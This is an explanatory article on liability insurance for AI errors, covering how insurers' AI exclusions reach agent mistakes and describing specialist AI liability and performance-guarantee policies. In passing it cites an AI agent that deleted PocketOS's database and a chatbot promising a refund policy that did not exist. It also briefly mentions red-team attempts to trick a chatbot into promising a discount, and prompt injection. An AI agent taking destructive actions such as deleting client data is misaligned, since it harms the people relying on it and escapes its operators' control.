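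Most AI agents fall within the definition of generative AI, which depends on what a system can create. An agent built on a language model can write text and code, even if the harm comes from something it did, such as opening a valve. Agents also usually act by generating text. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so by writing and sending a command. An argument that the harm came from an action and not from content would therefore probably fail. That argument would be stronger for a warehouse robot that uses a language model to interpret instructions and a separate, non-generative model to steer. If the steering model drives the robot into somebody, the policyholder can argue that the language model had nothing to do with the injury.

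Insurers have not settled on one definition of AI. *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (Gale, October 2025) reported that some were considering excluding all AI and others only generative AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, an article on the policyholder law blog Policyholder Pulse, reports that Hamilton Insurance Group has used wording about systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts. An agent that starts work automatically when an invoice arrives might fall outside that description, unless a court treats the invoice or the agent's standing instructions as a prompt.

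### Berkley's absolute exclusion

Berkley intends its exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Fiduciary liability insurance protects the people who run staff pension and benefit plans. The specimen that Hopkins showed London underwriters uses the same wording as Berkley's exclusion.

Its definition includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs can be predictions, recommendations or decisions as well as content, so the definition covers both the loan-scoring model and the vision system. It mostly matches the definition in the EU's AI Act, which Hopkins set out in the same presentation, but omits the Act's references to "varying levels of autonomy" and to systems that adapt after deployment. Policyholder Pulse points out that,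 read literally, the definition could apply to machine assistance that companies have used for years.

The exclusion's broadest part removes cover for claims based on the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. It is followed by a list of examples, several of which closely describe agent errors. They include inadequate AI policies or training, any product or service that incorporates AI, and promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent. The last would exclude a claim like the one against Air Canada. Another example is failure to detect content that a third party made with AI, so an accountant who relied on a bank statement forged with AI could lose cover without having used AI.

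The rest of the exclusion deals mainly with companies' statements and legal duties, and matters most for D&O cover. It removes cover for claims over what a company has said about AI, including its assessment of AI as a threat to its business. The exclusion would apply if shareholders sued a publisher for playing down the danger from AI competitors, even if none of the publisher's own systems had made a mistake. It also removes cover for claims over breaches of AI laws and over demands that the company investigate or respond to AI risks.

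By Leung and colleagues' count, Berkley's exclusion captures 39 of their 55 AI threats and the ISO forms capture only 3. The gap overstates the difference somewhat, because they counted only the threats that the ISO wording plainly captures and expect a broad reading of "arising out of" to capture many more. They also counted a threat as excluded whether or not the underlying policy would have paid for it, so their figures measure how wide each exclusion is, which can differ greatly from how much cover a business loses.

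### Four losses under the exclusions

The amount of cover lost depends on the policy as well as the exclusion. The table applies the forms to four losses and assumes that AI plainly caused each one.

| Loss | Insurance that might have paid | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | CG 35 08 | Berkley's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor | CGL, Coverage B | Removes cover | Removes cover | No effect | No effect for most advertisers; removes an advertising agency's E&O cover |
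| AI-written instructions lead to a customer's injury | CGL, Coverage A, or separate products cover | Removes CGL cover | No effect | Removes separate products cover | Little effect |
| An agent orders too much stock | Usually none | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes D&O cover if shareholders sue |
| An agent deletes a client's data | Technology E&O, perhaps cyber | Little or no effect | No effect | Little or no effect | Removes E&O cover |

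Suppose a mattress shop publishes an advertisement, written by a language model, that falsely says a rival's mattresses failed a fire test, and the rival sues for defamation. Coverage B would normally pay for the shop's defence and any damages, but both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove that cover. *The AI Coverage Gap*, by the US law firm Lathrop GPM, says it makes no difference whether the business built the AI tool or got it from someone else. Berkley's exclusion would matter if an advertising agency had produced the text for the shop, because the agency would claim on its E&O policy.

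Injuries are the most serious losses for which the ISO forms remove cover, because injury cover is a large part of why businesses buy CGL insurance. Suppose a ladder manufacturer uses a language model to rewrite its assembly instructions. The model leaves out the step that locks the legs, and a customer falls. CG 40 47 excludes the customer's injury, but CG 40 48 does not. The law firm Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* gives similar examples from construction, such as a faulty AI-generated structural calculation that leads to an accident. E&O and D&O policies commonly exclude bodily injury already, so Berkley's wording changes little for injuries.

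Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes another case where a company uses AI to investigate workplace accidents and the AI's output contributes to a worker's injury. Standard CGL policies already exclude injuries to the policyholder's own employees, so the AI exclusion would usually matter only if the injured person worked for someone else, such as a contractor.

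If a grocer's AI agent orders 4,000 cases of yogurt instead of 400, the grocer has to pay for them and nobody else is harmed, so the loss is purely first-party. Neither a CGL nor an E&O policy would have covered that loss even before the exclusions existed. Berkley's wording would matter only if the loss were large enough for shareholders to sue the directors over poor oversight.

If a software company's agent deletes a client's data, as in the PocketOS case, CGL cover is again of little use, and the company would claim on its technology E&O policy. If that policy carried Berkley's exclusion, the insurer could cite both the company's use of AI and the AI in its service as grounds for refusing to pay. Unless its cyber policy covered the loss, the company would have to pay for its own defence and any damages.

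The stock order and the deleted data are typical agent errors, and the ISO exclusions remove almost no CGL cover for either. This supports the view that the E&O exclusions matter more than the ISO ones, because CGL policies mostly never covered purely financial loss. That view is convincing for agents that handle money, stock and records, but less so for agents that deal with the public or control machines. A customer service agent that tells someone to mix two dangerous cleaning products can cause an injury, and CG 40 47 would remove the cover. The exclusion can also leave a business without an insurer-funded legal defence, even in a case where it would never have owed damages.

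The E&O exclusions don't reduce cover for businesses that never had E&O insurance, which may include many shops and hotels. Software firms and professional practices have the most to lose.

The insurance lawyer Crawford (2026) writes in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that US courts have sanctioned dozens of lawyers for filing documents citing cases that AI had invented. If a client sued over such a filing, a malpractice policy with an AI exclusion might not pay. Some insurers have also added exclusions to the E&O policies of architects and engineers. Leung and colleagues describe these exclusions as aimed at AI-generated specifications, code and drawings.

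E&O cover can also shrink without an obvious AI exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers may narrow definitions or limit the exceptions that restore cover. Crawford adds that an insurer might argue that a professional who passes on unchecked AI output never provided a "professional service". That argument looks weak, because a lawyer who signs a brief written by an unsupervised trainee is still providing a professional service, and malpractice insurance exists to cover services performed badly.

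### How far "arising out of" reaches

No court appears to have ruled yet on what an AI exclusion means. Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in 2026 that no leading case had shown how courts would interpret these exclusions, and in December Lyons still wrote of future disputes. McMullin expects the first disputes to concern E&O and D&O policies.

The timing rules in these policies make that likely. E&O and D&O policies usually respond to claims made during the policy period, so an exclusion added at renewal can remove cover for a claim about an earlier mistake. Most CGL policies respond to injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the lawsuit comes later. CG 40 47 therefore affects only injuries that happen after an insurer attaches it, which no insurer could do before January 2026. Before a court interprets the exclusion, such an injury has to lead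 to a lawsuit, a refusal to pay and a second lawsuit about the refusal.

For now, lawyers have to reason from older exclusions. Crawford writes that courts read "arising out of" broadly and require only a causal connection, so even claims slightly related to generative AI might fall within the ISO forms. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, an alert from the law firm Shumaker, says the AI system need not be the only cause of the loss. However, Policyholder Pulse notes that courts have refused to apply such phrases to every claim remotely connected to the excluded conduct.

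The ladder instructions show how much this leaves open to interpretation. If the language model omitted the locking step and nobody checked its work, the injury clearly arose out of generative AI. If an engineer forgot the step and the model only corrected the spelling, the customer would have fallen anyway, and the exclusion should not apply. The case is harder if the model omitted the step and an engineer reviewed the page without noticing. The manufacturer could blame the engineer's careless review, which its policy would normally cover. But the error would not have existed without the model, and under a broad reading of the exclusion that is probably enough for the insurer to deny the claim.

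In Crawford's more everyday example, an email program suggests a reply that contains a crucial typing error, and the sender doesn't notice. People would normally blame the sender for not proofreading, but a broad AI exclusion could remove the cover. Hamilton's wording would make that more likely than ISO's, because it also excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

Insurers sometimes write exclusions, especially in property policies, that apply regardless of any other cause that contributed to the loss. The ISO forms contain no such wording, so a policyholder can argue that a separate, covered cause, such as the engineer's carelessness, keeps the loss within the policy. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on the state's rules on losses with more than one cause.

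Policyholders also have an advantage when only some of the claims in a lawsuit are excluded. Policyholder Pulse explains that if a policy potentially covers any claim in a lawsuit, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. If the mattress maker sued the shop over both the advertisement and a salesman's false remarks, the insurer would probably have to pay for the shop's entire defence, although it might not have to pay damages for the advertisement. The rule helps less under the many D&O policies that reimburse legal costs instead of requiring the insurer to provide a defence.

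Fenwick notes that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. A claim that a hiring tool discriminated against applicants is normally an employment claim, whether or not the tool used AI. An AI exclusion makes cover depend on whether AI was involved. Claimants who want the defendant's insurer to pay therefore have a reason to leave AI out of their complaints. An injured customer can allege that a ladder's instructions were wrong, and the insurer may not learn until later that a language model wrote them.

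The insurer then has to prove the connection between the AI and the loss, just as Merck's insurers had to prove that their war exclusion applied. If records of what the AI system did are poor, the insurer may be unable to show that a model, rather than a member of staff, made the mistake. Outside such disputes, poor records usually hurt the business that needs to explain a loss.

### Unclear wording and empty cover

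Courts expect insurers to write exclusions clearly, and they interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026). They read the words as an ordinary person would understand them. If an exclusion has two reasonable meanings, courts normally choose the one that favours the policyholder.

In one case, a real estate agent had unwittingly used someone else's intellectual property, and the insurer relied on an exclusion that referred to "property". Mondaq's *Judge Applies Well Established Rules of Policy Interpretation* reports that the court rejected this argument because the rest of the exclusion was about money and intentional conduct, and reading "property" to include intangible things would have made its listed examples superfluous. The court also considered what a real estate agent would reasonably expect such a policy to cover. A business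 with a loan-scoring model could use similar reasoning against ISO's definition. If "responses" includes every possible output, there is little point in listing text, images, audio, video and code.

This approach is less useful against Berkley's exclusion. Its wording is extremely broad, but broad wording can still be clear, and courts generally apply clear wording. A policyholder may then have to argue that the cover is illusory, meaning that the exclusion removes so much that the policy no longer provides what the buyer paid for. Policyholder Pulse writes that courts have often refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover, and that technology companies may have the most persuasive cases.

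The strength of that argument depends heavily on the business. A company that sells AI agents and buys an E&O policy with Berkley's exclusion would have almost no cover left, since nearly every client claim would concern a product that incorporates AI. A restaurant with CG 40 47 on its CGL policy would still have cover for falls, burns and food poisoning, so a court is unlikely to call its policy empty. A marketing agency whose staff use AI for every draft falls between the two. Insurers can also point out that a buyer who accepted an exclusion labelled "absolute" could not reasonably have expected much AI cover.

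Policyholders' lawyers expect the argument to become stronger as AI spreads. Big "I" cites a Bain & Company report that 95% of US companies use generative AI. But a company that uses AI for some of its work may still have many losses in which AI played no part. The argument will be much stronger if AI contributes to most of the work that leads to claims.

The exclusions may also help businesses that hold older policies. Crawford argues that insurers would not need to exclude AI now unless their earlier policies covered it. PropertyCasualty360 says that ISO never contemplated AI exposure when it wrote its policies and that the exclusion forms clarify this intent, but also that attaching one "will generally result in a reduction of coverage". A policyholder would quote the second statement, because an insurer can only reduce cover that already exists. According to Policyholder Pulse, courts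 sometimes accept a later exclusion as evidence that an earlier policy was broader, which can help with injuries that happened before the insurer added the exclusion.

### The case for excluding AI, and the reply

Joe Lam, a vice president at Verisk who helped write the ISO forms, defends them as a way to keep insurance available. He told Insurance Journal that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it receives. If underwriters could not exclude the part of a risk they were unable to judge, "they might just walk away from the risk". By this argument, a restaurant is better off with a CGL policy that excludes generative AI than with no policy.

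The argument is reasonable, but it depends on insurers being willing to turn business away. McMullin sees pressure on them not to, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive when almost every customer uses AI. She thinks some insurers may cover the risk and charge extra for it. Lam's point is also a better reason to have an optional form than to attach it to every policy. An underwriter who knows that a restaurant uses AI only to write its menus has little reason to worry about it.

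Insurers' second argument is that AI can repeat an error many times. Lyons explains that AI can turn an isolated error into one that affects thousands of people, and that insurers have little claims history from which to price this. Chubb similarly says that AI changes losses through speed, scale, the difficulty of explaining what a system did, and dependence on suppliers. However, a human error in a printed manual can also reach 100,000 customers, and insurers have long covered defects that run through a whole batch of products. A fault in one foundation model that affects many unrelated businesses at once is harder for them to absorb.

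Insurers can also cite rising litigation. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report that Hill and Pocock wrote for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in association with MIT and Testudo, counts US lawsuits related to generative AI. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), the number of these lawsuits grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. It rose 59% from 2023 to 2024 and 137% from 2024 to 2025, and the total since 2020 passed 700.

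These percentages start from a very low base. If they describe the number of suits filed each year, there were roughly 30 to 35 suits in 2021 and about 350 in 2025, which is few for a country with as much litigation as the United States. Testudo sells insurance for generative AI liability, so it benefits if businesses worry about these suits.

The count of lawsuits shows that AI is producing more litigation, but it offers little evidence about how often a business's own agent makes a costly mistake. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the total, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims, here mostly privacy violations and misuse of personal data, 10.2%. The copyright suits that Crawford lists are against AI model developers over their training material. McMullin adds discrimination, consumer protection and securities claims to the main categories so far.

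Policyholders' lawyers such as Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) reply that AI is just another cause of loss, so a CGL policy should cover an injury caused by AI as it would any other injury, unless the insurer has excluded it. For the customer who fell from the ladder, it makes no difference whether a person or a language model left out the locking step. The argument is persuasive about what policies without an exclusion already cover, but it does not show that insurers must keep offering that cover at the same price.

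A business whose insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal can try to negotiate changes. Jones Day suggests removing vague phrases such as "arising out of", defining "AI" and "use" more precisely, and adding exceptions for incidental use or for traditional risks such as negligence and bodily injury. An exception for incidental use could protect the law firm whose email program suggested the wrong word, but it would do little for a software company whose agents carry out its main service. An exception for negligence would help that company far more, but most E&O claims allege negligence, so an insurer that agreed to it would give up most of the exclusion. Fenwick notes that some companies are considering captives, which are insurers they own, to fill the gap. Others can look for a policy that expressly covers AI errors.

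## Liability policies written for AI errors

A business that has lost its cover for AI errors, or never knew whether it had any, can buy a separate policy for them. Armilla has sold one since April 2025 and describes it in enough detail to show how this kind of insurance works. However, the descriptions are marketing text, and Armilla, which sells the cover through surplus-lines insurers, warns on its website that they "do not amend, modify, or supplement any actual policy".

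### Armilla and its insurers

Armilla began in Toronto in 2020 by testing other companies' AI systems for accuracy, robustness and fairness. It joined Lloyd's Lab, the market's programme for insurance start-ups, in 2023. Armilla says it became the first Lloyd's coverholder to deal only in AI liability a year later. Chaucer (2025), the Lloyd's insurer that sponsored Armilla's application, announced the new policy as worldwide third-party liability cover for US businesses.

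Armilla designs and sells its AI liability policy, while Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex carry the risk. In January 2026, Armilla raised the limit to $25 million per organisation for all claims together (Armilla, 2026). The policy also has a limit of $5 million per model, according to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*.

The lower limit, $5 million per model, could matter more than the higher one. A company might run five agents on the same foundation model. If the policy counts each agent as a model, the company could have up to $25 million of cover. If it counts only the foundation model, cover for a fault that affects all five agents might be capped at $5 million. The marketing text does not define "model", so a buyer needs to check the definition in the policy.

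Chaucer has also invested in Armilla. MGAs usually earn commission on what they sell, which can tempt them to accept poor risks. Chaucer gains if Armilla grows, but it also has to pay claims if Armilla accepts poor risks. Tom Graham, Chaucer's head of partnership, told the Financial Times that it would not sign policies for AI systems it judged excessively prone to breakdown.

### What the policy covers

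Armilla lists six insured causes of loss, and the table gives an example of each. The loan model and the purchasing agent come from Armilla's illustrations, and the other examples are invented.

| Insured cause | Loss it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Other people's financial losses from inaccurate output | A loan model misjudges applicants and a partner bank loses money |
| Model output | Claims over content, such as defamation or disclosure of trade secrets | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
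| Agent mistakes | Claims over wrong decisions, or failure to refer a case to a person | A purchasing agent sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers |
| Data leakage without a breach | Claims and investigations after a system reveals private information | A chatbot tells one customer another customer's address |
| Property damage | Damage to other people's property | An agent that controls a warehouse's cooling lets a client's stock spoil |
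| Regulatory violations | Defence costs and fines in investigations of AI underperformance | A regulator investigates a biased hiring tool |

Covering these causes settles several doubts about older policies. A data leak can be covered even if no hacker was involved, and an agent's wrong decision can be covered even if it doesn't fit a definition of professional services. However, the policy covers only claims by third parties and investigations by regulators. In another of Armilla's illustrations, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer does not offer, customers bring a class action for the refunds, and the policy pays the settlement. If an agent had paid those refunds itself, the retailer would have lost the same money, but a policy for third-party losses would not normally repay it because nobody would have sued.

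Armilla called the cover "all-risks" when it raised the limit. Insurers normally use that term for a policy that covers every cause of loss except those it excludes, but Armilla's public descriptions list causes it covers. Outsiders cannot tell how much the term adds to the cover without seeing the exclusions.

Armilla also said that the policy now included traditional general liability cover. That would normally include bodily injury, but bodily injury is not listed in any of the six causes. The ladder manufacturer in the earlier example, whose insurer had excluded injuries arising from generative AI, should therefore ask Armilla to confirm in writing that the policy covers such injuries. The same announcement limited cover for fines to "insurable" ones, a word missing from some of Armilla's other descriptions. The word matters because insurers in many places cannot legally pay certain fines.

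### From application to policy

A business applies through a broker. Armilla's underwriters consider a technical evaluation of the system, documents showing how the business governs its AI, and data on lawsuits, incidents and regulation. The questions in Armilla's *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI* indicate that they also ask about earlier incidents.

Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* warns that an incomplete or inaccurate answer about AI use on an application could lead an insurer to deny a claim or rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed. A correct answer can also quickly go out of date. A retailer might tell the underwriter that a person approves every refund above $100, then raise the threshold to $1,000 three months later because the agent is doing well. If the agent then wrongly refuses or grants refunds between those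 amounts, the insurer may argue that it never agreed to insure that arrangement. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking the insurer which changes it must report during the year.

According to Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025), the company then tests the system by comparing its outputs with known correct answers and by red teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker. For a customer service chatbot, testers might ask 1,000 questions whose answers they already know, count the mistakes, and then try to trick the chatbot into promising a discount. Armilla also looks at the system's architecture, training data and setting, and the controls around it. The Star reports that Armilla checks whether the client's risk management follows international standards.

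Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, argues that testing can substitute for a long claims history. He told Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, that the company can "project out the probability of that model failing". Testing can show how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, which a questionnaire can't. It is less useful for estimating how much a wrong answer will cost, and the results apply only to the system as it was when tested. If a supplier replaces the underlying model a month later, the insurer may be covering a system it has not tested.

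Armilla also sells its tests separately. Armilla's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts* offers to help clients fix the weaknesses the tests find, and the results feed into its insurance. This could make the insured systems safer, but Armilla may then judge a system it helped repair, so the insurers carrying the risk have good reason to check its work.

Armilla declines to insure AI applications related to medical diagnostics or focused on mental health, whatever their test results. An error in either area could seriously injure someone. Other healthcare uses may still qualify, since Armilla's January 2026 announcement named healthcare as a priority sector. For example, it might cover a hospital's billing agent but would not cover a system that reads the hospital's scans.

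### When a mistake triggers payment

At launch, the policy would pay for an AI's mistakes only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla reposted. For example, it might pay if the share of correct information a chatbot gave fell from 95% to 85%.

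Under that test, Air Canada might have received nothing for its chatbot's promise of a cheaper fare. Armilla told the newspaper that its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, but one wrong answer about bereavement fares doesn't show that it had. The law firm Browne Jacobson read the new policy the same way in May 2025, describing it as aimed at AI whose performance declines over time. The firm thought it would cover some of the best-known AI errors, "although by no means all".

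The test makes sense because a decline in performance is less predictable than a chatbot's usual mistakes and therefore more suitable for insurance. A chatbot that is 95% accurate and answers 10,000 questions a month will get about 500 wrong, and its owner knows this when deploying it. An insurer that covered these mistakes would have to charge their expected cost plus its own expenses, so the owner would do better to pay for them itself.

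Businesses usually buy liability insurance because an ordinary mistake is occasionally very expensive. An accountant's errors and omissions (E&O) policy can cover a mistake even if the accountant has made no more mistakes than last year. A policy that pays only after an AI agent's average performance declines would not cover an agent that carries out 100,000 commands correctly and then deletes a client's database, because its record would still be almost perfect.

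It is unclear how far Armilla still requires an agent to have underperformed before it covers a claim. *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes the agent cover as applying to "claims arising from agent actions" and does not mention underperformance. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* refers instead to claims from "underperforming AI agents". In the purchasing illustration, the policy lists a "Model Metric" for the accuracy of the agent's orders, and the agent falls below it before the clients claim. The retailer's chatbot illustration does not mention a metric. Armilla may have broadened the cover since 2025, or it may apply different tests to different systems. Anyone insuring an agent should ask whether one serious mistake is enough to trigger the cover.

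If the policy does require a decline in accuracy, the business has to prove one. A claims handler who checks only 20 answers might find 17 correct, or 85%, but a chatbot that is still 95% accurate will get 17 or fewer right in about one in thirteen such samples. If 170 of 200 randomly chosen answers are correct, chance is not a plausible explanation for the lower score. The business therefore has to keep enough of its agent's past work to measure its accuracy, and agree with the insurer on what counts as a correct answer.

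The people making the claim also need a legal basis for it. Armilla (2025) said that adopters of AI needed protection "regardless of fault", and its policy is triggered by the system's performance, whether or not anyone was negligent. This is useful when a contract makes a business liable even though it took reasonable care. The policy does not make a business liable when it otherwise would not be, though it may still pay to defend the claim.

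Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* suggests that AI vendors ask whether their existing policies define how to decide that AI caused a loss, or leave that decision to the insurer. Buyers should ask the same about Armilla's own policy.

### What the policy leaves out

The largest gap is first-party loss, such as the grocer's surplus yogurt or the cost of rebuilding deleted records. Armilla's policy may pay customers harmed by the same mistake, but it does not replace cyber or business interruption cover.

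Staff often use AI tools that their employer has not approved and may not know about, which security specialists call shadow AI. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product publicly described as covering shadow AI, and they found several exclusions that would remove cover for it. A policy that covers only the systems it lists will not cover an unapproved tool.

Promises made in contracts also need attention. A vendor may agree to compensate a customer for anything its AI gets wrong, even where the law would not otherwise make it pay. Armilla says that technology E&O policies typically exclude this extra liability, and presents its own cover as an answer. But such promises do not appear among its six insured causes, so a vendor should ask whether the policy covers the particular clause it has signed. (Armilla also sells a performance warranty, which is a separate product.)

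### Vanguard AI and overlapping policies

Many buyers of AI cover already have technology E&O insurance, and some of those policies would pay for AI errors, but the amount may be too small. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times that a general policy with a $5 million limit might cap AI-related liabilities at $25,000. A separate AI policy can provide a much larger limit, but then each insurer can say the other should pay.

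Vanguard AI, which Chaucer and Armilla launched in February 2026, combines Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O cover with Armilla's AI liability policy. It is meant to settle in advance which policy responds to a claim. According to Chaucer, its own policy remains the first to respond to data breaches, ransomware, system outages and claims over technology services. Armilla's policy covers wrong outputs, underperforming models and agent actions "where no cyber event has occurred". The package provides $25 million or more of AI liability cover and $10 million of cyber cover.

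Separate limits keep one kind of loss from using up the cover for another. If a faulty agent leads to $10 million of claims in March and ransomware strikes in September, the cyber limit is still intact. The separation also suits Chaucer, whose head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, told Armilla (2026) that the danger was AI distorting "coverage lines it was never priced for". The announcement describes AI liability as "carved out" into Armilla's policy, so if a client later dropped that policy, Chaucer's might not cover AI liability.

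The pairing could help most when nobody can establish what happened, such as when a suspected prompt injection has left no trace. A client's claim should then fall under one policy or the other. The business still can't be sure that its own losses are covered, because only Chaucer's policy covers those.

Some losses fit both descriptions. The PocketOS deletion was an agent's action with no obvious cyber event, but it was also a system outage and a failure of a technology service. The package divides such claims "by harm" under "predefined allocation rules", which neither company has published. Reinsurance News reports that the companies will apportion claims according to the source of harm. That could be a different test, because it depends on what originally went wrong rather than on the type of harm the client suffered.

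### One loss under two policies

An invented example shows how much the difference could matter. A company uses an AI agent to run an ordering service for hotels, and has agreed under its insurance policy to keep at least 95% of orders correct.

The company and its insurer chose that figure to measure the agent's performance. The AI policy has a $5 million limit above a $100,000 retention, and the technology E&O policy has a $10 million limit above a $250,000 retention.

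After an update, the share of correct orders falls to 88%. For two weeks the agent sends orders to the wrong suppliers, and the hotels claim $5 million in extra costs. The company spends $600,000 on lawyers for these claims. In Armilla's chatbot illustration, defence costs count towards the limit, so this part of the loss comes to $5.6 million. The agent also submits so many duplicate orders that the service crashes for two days, leading to another $1.25 million in claims and legal fees.

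If the insurers divide the loss by type of harm, the AI policy covers the wrong orders and the E&O policy covers the outage. The AI policy pays its full $5 million limit for the orders, and the company bears the other $600,000, which is the retention plus the $500,000 above the limit. The E&O policy pays $1 million for the outage after its retention. If the insurers assign the loss by cause instead, the whole $6.85 million falls under the AI policy because the agent caused all of it, but that policy still pays only $5 million.

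The table adds a smaller version of the same event, with $1 million of losses from wrong orders and $200,000 from the outage.

| Total loss | Division | AI policy pays | E&O policy pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.85 million | By type of harm | $5 million | $1 million | $850,000 |
| $6.85 million | By source of harm | $5 million | Nothing | $1.85 million |
| $1.2 million | By type of harm | $900,000 | Nothing | $300,000 |
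| $1.2 million | By source of harm | $1.1 million | Nothing | $100,000 |

Dividing the loss by type saves the company $1 million in the large case because it can use two limits, but costs it $200,000 more in the small case because it bears two retentions. A buyer worried mainly about very large losses should therefore prefer a division by type, and could ask for a single retention when both policies cover the same event.

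Which policy covers a loss also matters to the insurers. Chaucer has a share in both policies in the package, which may make disputes less likely. But AXIS and Convex also back Armilla's cover, so moving a loss from one policy to the other can change who pays.

### Other designs

HSB, a Munich Re company, launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026. AgentInsured (2026), an anonymous market guide and therefore a weak source, describes it as covering bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. If that description is right, the policy's cover closely matches what the ISO exclusions remove from CGL policies. It would suit businesses like the mattress shop and the ladder manufacturer, but would do little for a software firm whose agent causes clients only financial loss.

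Testudo, another MGA backed by Lloyd's, sells generative AI liability cover to mid-sized companies and began underwriting in January 2026. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that Testudo can quote within an hour, using "high-level factors" about the client, the provider of its foundation model, and what it uses the model for. Testudo also scans US lawsuits to see where liability is arising and helps clients reduce their exposure.

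That is far quicker than testing each system, and may be good enough for a company that uses a well-known model to draft its marketing. It is less convincing for agents because two companies can use the same model for the same task but give it very different permissions. AgentInsured lists Testudo's limit as $9.25 million. Leung and colleagues judged that Testudo publicly claims to cover 22 of their 55 AI threats, compared with 30 for Armilla.

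According to The Star, the broker Founder Shield includes "AI malfunction and hallucination" in professional services policies, a type of cover that businesses already buy. One policy then covers both the professional's mistakes and the AI's, which avoids some disputes between insurers. But AI claims may use up the limit that the business needs for its other claims. Vanguard AI's separate limits prevent this.

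For an extra charge, these policies can also cover harm beyond computer networks, such as AI ordering too much stock for a company. This might fill the grocer's gap in cover, but only if the extension covers the policyholder's own loss as well as a client's, and if the grocer can buy a policy intended for professional firms.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up founded by four Stanford classmates, combines insurance with control of the AI agents. It emerged from stealth in October 2026 with $10 million of funding, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor's plan to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and back the remaining risk with its own money.

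Armilla's tests take place before the policy begins, whereas Harbor would monitor the agent while it works. Harbor's software could stop a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, and its records could help show what happened when it failed to stop one. Harbor would then have an awkward role in the claim, because its own software had let the command through. Its $10 million in funding is also small for an insurer. That is less than half the maximum limit on a single Armilla policy, and it has to cover staff pay too, so Harbor would need other insurers' capital to offer large limits to many customers.

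## Performance guarantees for AI models

Armilla's liability policy pays when other people make claims against a business over its AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a different kind of cover, called aiSure. An AI developer promises its customer that a model will reach a stated level of performance, and compensates the customer if the model falls short. Munich Re then reimburses the developer. The first aiSure policy covered a fraud-detection model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Sales were slow at first, according to Banham's *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (2022), and Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team only in 2021.

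A developer that guarantees a result in its contract owes the customer money if the model doesn't deliver it, however careful the developer was. Under ordinary liability insurance, the customer has to show that the developer was legally responsible for a loss, usually because it was careless. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at Mosaic, a specialist insurer that sells aiSure cover with Munich Re, told The Royal Gazette that insurers have long covered payments that a contract obliges a client to make (*Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*).

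Developers buy the cover largely because it helps them sell their products. A bank that doubts a start-up's claims may trust a guarantee backed by a large reinsurer. Munich Re suggests that an insured guarantee can replace a long trial of the product. That seems optimistic, because a trial on the bank's own data is one of the best ways to check whether the promised figure is realistic.

### From the promise to the payment

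The developer and its customer first choose what to measure and what level to promise. Bertram's examples are a model that values property to within 10% of the sale price, a system that finds 95% of defects, and a tool that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure for fraud. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and catches no fraud. A sensible guarantee also limits false alarms, because a model can catch all the fraud by blocking every transaction.

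The insurer then needs to know how the model performs on held-out data, meaning records the developer kept out of training, because a model can score very well on the records it was trained on. The most recent records usually make the best test because they are most like the ones the model will process next.

Munich Re also examines how the developer works. Before it insured the cybersecurity company Deep Instinct, its specialists spent a week at the company's research centre in Tel Aviv, according to Deep Instinct's *Two Industry-leading Warranties Support a Unique Customer Promise* (2021). They studied how the company collected data, trained its model, used customer feedback and made updates.

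Munich Re uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to fall short of its guaranteed performance, and this depends on how much the results varied as well as on their average. Suppose two fraud models have each caught 96.5% of fraud over two years, but one stayed between 96% and 97% every month while the other ranged from 92% to 99%. A monthly guarantee of 95% is much riskier for the second model. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) therefore lists variation over time and between subsets of the data among the things Munich Re reviews. Prosiegel, a Munich Re underwriter, describes the insured risk as "errors above expectation", so the developer or its customer still bears the cost of the expected errors.

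After deployment, the developer compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The main danger is model drift, a fall in performance as real data diverge from the training data. Prosiegel distinguishes two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a lender that trained its model on salaried employees starts to attract freelancers. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but no longer predict the same result, as when borrowers with a given income default more often after interest rates rise. House valuation systems lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust when prices fell, according to the podcast Data Science Conversations.

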